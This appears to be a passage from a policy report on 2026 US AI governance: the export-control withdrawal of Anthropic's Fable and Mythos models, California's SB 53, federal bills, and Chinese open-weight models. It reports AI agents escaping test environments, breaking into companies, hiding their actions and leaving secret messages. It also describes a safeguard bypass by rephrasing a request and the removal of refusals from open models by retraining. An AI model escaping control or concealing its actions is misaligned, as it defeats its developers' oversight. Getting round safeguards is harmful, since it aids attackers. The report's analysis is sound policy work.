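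Insurers can also pay only so much. The entire American property and casualty insurance industry had a surplus of only about $1 trillion in 2024, and needs it for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Nuclear power has had a similar problem since the 1950s. American reactor owners have to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. But the law caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond that.

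Compulsory insurance would also depart from the no-regulation option, because legislators would have to pass a law specifying who needs cover and how much. If there were only one insurer, a developer it rejected could not legally operate, so the insurer would have much the same power as a government licensing body.

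## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Lawsuits usually follow an injury, and no federal statute sets up a process for blocking a dangerous AI model before it causes one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models. Americans lost access along with everyone else.

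### From Mythos to a secret framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a model could help banks and hospitals repair their systems, but also help criminals break into them. Officials drafted an executive order giving the government 90 days to review such models, but Trump rejected the draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, a version with a 30-day limit.

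The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The document states that nothing in this plan authorises a compulsory licence.

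A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to a few partners working on cyber-defence. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick had given no details of the danger. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everybody.

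On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners rather than to the public. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the limited release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

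Officials met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework Trump had ordered, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that they would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. According to Semafor, they had previewed it to a select group of technology companies. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked them to publish it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in them. In early November the White House's cyber office declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

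### How an export rule emptied the home market

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Three things turned a law about foreign trade into a ban at home.

1. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer in San Francisco therefore counts as Canada.
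2. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first.
3. A company that sells access over the internet seldom knows its users' nationality. If it has to exclude every foreigner at once, it has to exclude everyone.

The bureau had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

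The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published. He cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses that covers users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

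It is also unclear whether answering a prompt counts as an export. A Fable user receives text and never sees the model's parameters, and the bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the bureau does not treat sharing finished software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can work backwards from that software to its source code.

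Rozenshtein finds the government's authority at least plausible, because the regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. That argument supports blocking certain answers better than blocking all foreigners' access. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

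Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. It could apply for a licence, but only from the department that had issued the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Congress has also exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual statute for challenging agencies in court, so a company has to make a narrower claim, for instance that officials exceeded their powers or violated the constitution.

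One customer, the litigation software maker Legion LegalTech, did sue on 23 June, but it dropped the case after the government withdrew the order a week later (Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*). No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, and Commerce could send another letter like it.

### Was Fable dangerous?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the workaround made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, possibly within weeks. That is a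 sensible reason for a short pause, since defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers find them.

Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw the Amazon report, told The Atlantic that Fable had refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but had complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". She concluded that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

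Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although Moussouris said the company was not paying her. The government has published nothing to rebut the result, and Kessler told the committee only that officials had made their own assessment.

A shutdown is worth its cost if it reduces the expected damage from a disaster by more than that cost. Suppose a major cyberattack would do $50 billion of damage and withdrawing the model costs its users $500 million. The withdrawal is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of an attack by more than one percentage point. If attackers can get the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable barely changes that probability, however capable Fable is.

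The government's best argument is that the Amazon researchers might have found only the first of many gaps. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, so a broader bypass could give criminals help that no other public model offered. Anthropic concedes that somebody will probably find one eventually. But American and British officials had both reviewed Fable before its release, as CEPA points out, and Anthropic had openly described the risk. That risk was therefore a poor reason to give the company only 90 minutes.

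### Licensing without rules

Critics on the left and right agree that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model. It objects to a president using that power in secret, without a law from Congress or a clear way to challenge the decision in court. A president could, for instance, give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other.

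The free-market R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer works, opposes the power itself. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that Commerce imposed the same system of advance permission that Trump's order disclaimed, with even less process. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the order did not forbid what Commerce did. Its licensing clause establishes only that the order's own section on frontier models creates no power to require advance permission, and another clause leaves agencies' existing powers intact.

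| | Voluntary review under the order | Export controls on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | May decline | Had to comply |
| Timing | Before release | Three days after release |
| Main decision-maker | NSA director, on which models qualify | Commerce secretary |
| Standard | Classified test of hacking ability | None published |
| Length | Up to 30 days | No end date, 18 days in practice |

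OpenAI's case is better evidence of licensing than Anthropic's. The government did not send OpenAI an order, but the company still held back GPT-5.6 for about two weeks and then waited for approval. When asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal". After seeing a rival lose its best product in one evening, a developer may feel it has to comply with a request.

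*What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for releasing a model as capable as Mythos, whereas an applicant for an ordinary licence at least knows what to do. The government had not yet built its classified tests when Lutnick sent his letter. By then it had also reportedly told Commerce's AI testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

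### The feud with the Pentagon

Other critics suspect that the export controls were revenge for an earlier dispute. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. A federal judge concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of power. When the government imposed the export controls, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated them and wrote that they showed why the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

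The rest of the evidence fits a revenge motive less well. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. Officials also held back OpenAI's model, although they were on good terms with OpenAI. They gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but Sacks says they had asked Anthropic first.

The feud may have made officials more willing to believe the worst about Anthropic without being their main reason for acting, but nobody outside the government can tell. Rothrock makes this point about secrecy in general, arguing that the hidden records might show careful, even-handed standards, but customers saw one model disappear while a rival with the same ability stayed on sale. Published criteria would protect companies from real favouritism and the government from false accusations of it.

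### What the shutdown cost

Legion's engineers discovered the ban when Fable stopped working in the middle of their projects. Rothrock was working on four large projects and says that switching models sets development back by weeks. If Legion had already launched a product that depended on Fable, lawyers with court deadlines would have lost it without warning. The company has since had to consider moving engineers from new products to backup systems. All of its developers except Rothrock are in Canada, so a future order based on nationality could shut them out even if American customers kept their access.

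Besides losing 18 days of sales, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. These may be good safety measures, but Anthropic agreed to them while its best products were off the market, and no law requires the same of its competitors.

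The withdrawal also interrupted defensive work, because the partners using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws had to stop. Most were still waiting for access when the first American organisations regained it.

The order may also have made foreign customers wary. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios in *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) that the order undercut the administration's own programme for selling American AI abroad. A European hospital that loses its software overnight has the same problem whatever the motive for the order, though Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cautions Europeans against reading it as a weapon aimed at allies.

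### A test of having no rules

The Trump administration had largely favoured no regulation, but it intervened within ten days of saying it would not require licences. Officials who believe that a model threatens national security will look for a legal power to stop it, and they may find one in an old statute written for other purposes. Developers cannot plan for such sudden interventions, and the risk of them may discourage investment more than a known rule would.

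Acting this way had advantages. Commerce stopped a model three days after its release. In December, the European Commission, which had a detailed AI law, was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about the summer's hacking incidents. If Fable had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, speed would have mattered far more than procedure. The intervention also put no direct duties on hospitals, employers or small developers.

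A law could keep most of that speed by letting officials suspend a model at once, then requiring them to give reasons within days and letting a judge review those reasons. Anthropic says it would accept a power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process, and bills in Congress would create such powers. The government has good reason to hide the details of its hacking tests, since they could help attackers. But as Protect Democracy argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), Trump's order classifies only those tests. Officials could publish the rest, including how they choose trusted partners.

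Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. About 100 organisations reportedly get new models before the public does, and Rothrock does not know how to apply for early access or whether Legion's competitors already have it.

The government's power depended on Anthropic being an American company that ran Fable on servers it controlled. Commerce could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and the voluntary framework reportedly excludes open models.

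Trump's order provides only for tests of hacking ability, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never qualify for review. The review also comes shortly before release, which is too late to stop agents from escaping during a developer's earlier tests, as OpenAI's did that summer. Neither the order nor the export controls helped job applicants rejected by biased software or teenagers encouraged by a chatbot to stop eating.

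## California's rules for frontier developers and the bills in Congress

California regulates frontier developers directly, whatever anyone uses their models for. Since January 2026, SB 53, a state law, has required them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and several bills in Congress would go further. All of these regulate the developer, an option missing from the usual choice between a global regulator, use-case rules and no rules. The chapter on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act works in much the same way.

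One state can do this because so many developers have their headquarters in California, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier developers in August 2024 with SB 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. Lawfare reported that the bill would have imposed a form of liability on developers, and that OpenAI was among its many opponents in Silicon Valley.

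Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

This objection to SB 1047 is poor, because a model that can help somebody make a pathogen can do so even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails. The developer would have had to test for that ability once per model, however many basic functions the model performed. The objection would be a good one to a law on hiring software, where the harm depends on how the employer uses it.

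Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. This is a better argument than the first, which supports regulating fewer models, but it supports regulating more of them.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and also applies regardless of where anyone deploys a model. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers, with no general duty of care and no shutdown requirement. The burden on developers therefore probably mattered more to Newsom than the reason he gave for vetoing SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment notes that state legislators moved from liability towards transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

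Newsom had also wanted more evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group he convened after the veto, set out principles based on existing research but took no position on any bill. SB 53 cites the group's work in its opening findings.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. The total includes later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliated companies, have extra duties.

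| Duty or penalty | Any frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Include risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | No | Yes |
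| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to stop eating, or biased hiring software.

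Under SB 53, a developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model's parameters from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so each developer chooses its own standard, and the state can fine it for breaking that standard. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons for the change.

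Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that the report contributed to being fired, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. Other employees, such as an engineer who notices a problem on another team, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

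New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in mid-2026, with some additional requirements. KPMG (2026) suggests that these laws could together become a national standard in practice, since a developer would rather follow one set of procedures than three.

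### Is anyone complying?

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

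The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own standards. A developer can write a vague framework and, when accused of a breach, say it meant something else. Before SB 53, such an accusation would have affected only the developer's reputation, as with OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power for its safety team, but now a court could decide what the framework means.

The public cannot easily tell whether the law is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027. After the summer's hacking incidents, state lawmakers told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law.

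A $1 million fine would be 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year. A developer that follows SB 53 is therefore probably more worried about bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses its broken promises as evidence, than about the fine.

### When models under test broke into real companies

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that in a separate incident OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped an isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In Anthropic's four cases, the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta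 and Google confirmed similar break-ins.

Use-case rules did not cover any of these incidents. SB 53 looks better suited, since it regulates the developer and covers internal use. But it defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, causing death or injury. No injuries came to light.
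2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The break-in came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. OpenAI lost control, but again apparently without injuries.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

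Only the fourth might fit, because the agents tried to hide what they had done and left secret messages inside OpenAI's systems. But OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" that the break-in triggered a duty to report in California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic's cases fit even less well, because the company found no attempt at concealment.

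Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Newsom had criticized the bill for ignoring deployment, but the incident that most needed a rule happened before deployment.

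SB 53 still gave California more ways to respond than a use-case law would have. OpenAI's framework has to explain how the company manages the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use, and the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI followed the framework. Legislators could also close the reporting gap by deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the third category.

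On 22 August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding stricter cybersecurity rules and monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*. The company had opposed SB 53 a year earlier.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly, so a legal duty to report it might have changed little in that case. Such a duty matters more for a company that would rather not report an incident. LawAI argues that reports of real incidents help governments understand a technology that companies know far better, and could settle disagreements about how dangerous the technology is.

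### Why regulate the company?

SB 53 covers a developer because of a model's training, but how many duties the developer has depends on its revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed relying on the company's size instead. They suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development, and use $1 billion as an example.

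One of their reasons is that training computation has become a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers increasingly improve models by letting them reason for longer. Another is that many dangers come from what a company does rather than from any finished model. A company might protect its models' parameters badly, give an unreleased model too much freedom inside the company, or fail to notice an employee stealing its methods. A regulator that examined only finished models could miss all of these. Governments already supervise large banks as companies, without licensing every loan.

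The 2026 incidents support this argument because better isolation and monitoring inside OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. A company-wide rule would also apply to a developer that was equally careless with several models, each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

A spending threshold would also cover rich companies with few customers. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. SB 53's revenue test, which exempts small firms, would also exempt such a company from the safety framework requirement and from fines under the Act, even if it trained a frontier model. The company would have to report incidents, but if it never released the model, it would not have to publish even the basic report, however dangerous the model was.

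A small company with a very capable model is the harder problem. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about a twenty-fifth of the computation at which SB 53 covers a developer, and better training methods will let more capable models stay below that threshold. A spending trigger would not solve this, because training with less computation also costs less.

Legislators could instead regulate models by ability, but someone would have to test a huge number of them to find the dangerous ones, and a start-up could not know in advance whether the law applied to it. A threshold based on computation or spending is easier to apply, although it misses some dangerous models. California's legislature accepted this limitation in SB 53 and acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller developers may need regulation later. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology is to review the definitions every year,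 starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is persuasive as long as governments use what they learn. A published framework does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and SB 53 gives California no power to block its release.

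### What Congress is considering

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. Its safety duties resembled SB 53's, but its penalties could reach $1 million a day. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains.

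The sponsors then wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, it takes account of what a company spends on AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers:

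- Every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly outside audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a private verifier, licensed by the government, to judge whether their models' expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks.

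The bill counts any loss of control as a critical incident, even without injuries, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including one a company uses only internally. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The secretary would have to state the reasons, and the developer could challenge the order at a hearing and then in court. No other federal official or power could restrict a model on those grounds, so the government could not use export controls against an alleged catastrophic risk, the way critics say it did with Fable.

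One provision of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) seems badly designed because it lets officials raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. Officials could exempt companies as large training runs become routine, but they could not extend the rules to a developer that used cheaper methods to build a dangerous model below the thresholds. The main objection to thresholds is that they miss such models.

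In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The bill's duty of care resembles the one in SB 1047 and might draw the same complaint as Colorado's repealed law, that nobody knows beforehand how much care is enough.

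Anthropic has circulated its own bill. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

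Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

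| Proposal | Trigger | Power to block a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | None reported | No state rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties by revenue and spending | Commerce secretary, by temporary emergency order | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
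| Senate draft | Most capable models | Government, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's bill | Developers of advanced models | Government, after convincing a court | Overrides some state laws |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | Outright ban, plus a pause | None reported |
| Casar's plan for the next Congress | AI that builds better AI | Outright ban | None reported |

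Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

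None of these proposals had become law by 5 December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The Senate negotiators had not published a text by mid-September either. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

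### Should federal rules replace the states'?

The Obernolte-Trahan proposals have met more opposition over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, than over their safety rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it "net-negative" because it would override so many state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, told Roll Call that it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum.

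The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this criticism by leaving in place general law, rules on deployers and users, and laws protecting children. New York City could still require audits of hiring tools, and a family could still sue over a suicide. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and enforce the main reporting and verification rules.

It would, however, override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A federal regulator has advantages over the states, including access to secret information about weapons and authority over developers nationwide. But if it was short of staff or reluctant to act, no state could compensate with stricter rules. The Trump administration's reliance on an accord without penalties makes that a reasonable worry.

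The cost of paperwork alone is a weak basis for frontier companies' complaints about a patchwork of state laws. Even if all fifty states had their own version of SB 53 and each cost a company $2 million a year, the total would be $100 million, or 0.5 percent of revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year. Contradictory rules would be a more serious problem, for instance if one state required a safeguard that another banned.

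Congress could reduce the duplication without overriding the states. SB 53 already allows California to accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, so a developer could meet both sets of reporting requirements by following the federal rules.

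## Chinese models that anyone can download

California's SB 53 and most of the bills in Congress work by putting pressure on developers. That is difficult to do with an open-weight model from China, because the developer is abroad and the model is a file that anyone can copy. An order like the one against Fable 5 could not recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026.

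*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), neither the developer nor a regulator can track the files once users have changed them and passed them on.

Users can also remove the safeguards. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and close abusers' accounts, but someone with a private copy can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of this at a few thousand dollars of computing for a recent model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 resisted manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open models it had tested, but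 this resistance hardly matters to someone who can change the model.

### One model under two sets of rules

At home, Chinese developers face some of the strictest AI rules in the world. The main ones are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to meet three requirements.

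1. It assesses the service's security, which includes checking for banned political content. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company samples at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers have to be acceptable.
2. It registers the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.
3. It labels what the service generates. Since September 2025 this has meant visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden ones in the files' metadata.

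These duties don't apply to companies and laboratories that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A factory in Shenzhen can therefore run Kimi for its own engineers without registering anything, and an American company can offer it to millions of American customers without registering in China.

The rules still affect the weights indirectly. A developer that also runs a chatbot in China has a reason to train its model to pass the assessment, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Chinese models are released with some political discipline built in. Foreign users therefore get a model that may avoid subjects the Communist Party dislikes, but without the monitoring that surrounds it in China, and they can try to train the avoidance away.

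Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights, and infers that the government has not yet found the risk unacceptable. Beijing's reasons for allowing publication are partly economic. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that China has only 5 percent of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang explain that publishing a model lets developers elsewhere improve it and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to it. A bank or an army that has the weights can also run the model offline, so no supplier can cut off its access.

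That could change, though none of the measures described here is law. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, though any limits might apply only to future models. At a roundtable held by China's supreme court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic models. They would submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and would mostly keep the weights of the most sensitive models private.

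### Airbnb, DoorDash and the size of the gap

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models, and their Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November 2026. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one could take six months.

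Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how common this is. The committees looked closely at only three companies, including Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their evidence proves that large American businesses rely on Chinese models for everyday work, but not what share of businesses do. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese open models overtook American ones in worldwide downloads in 2025.

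The models are popular partly because they are nearly as good as the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

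| Ability | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best overall | 93 days |
| General (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, best American | 177 days |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

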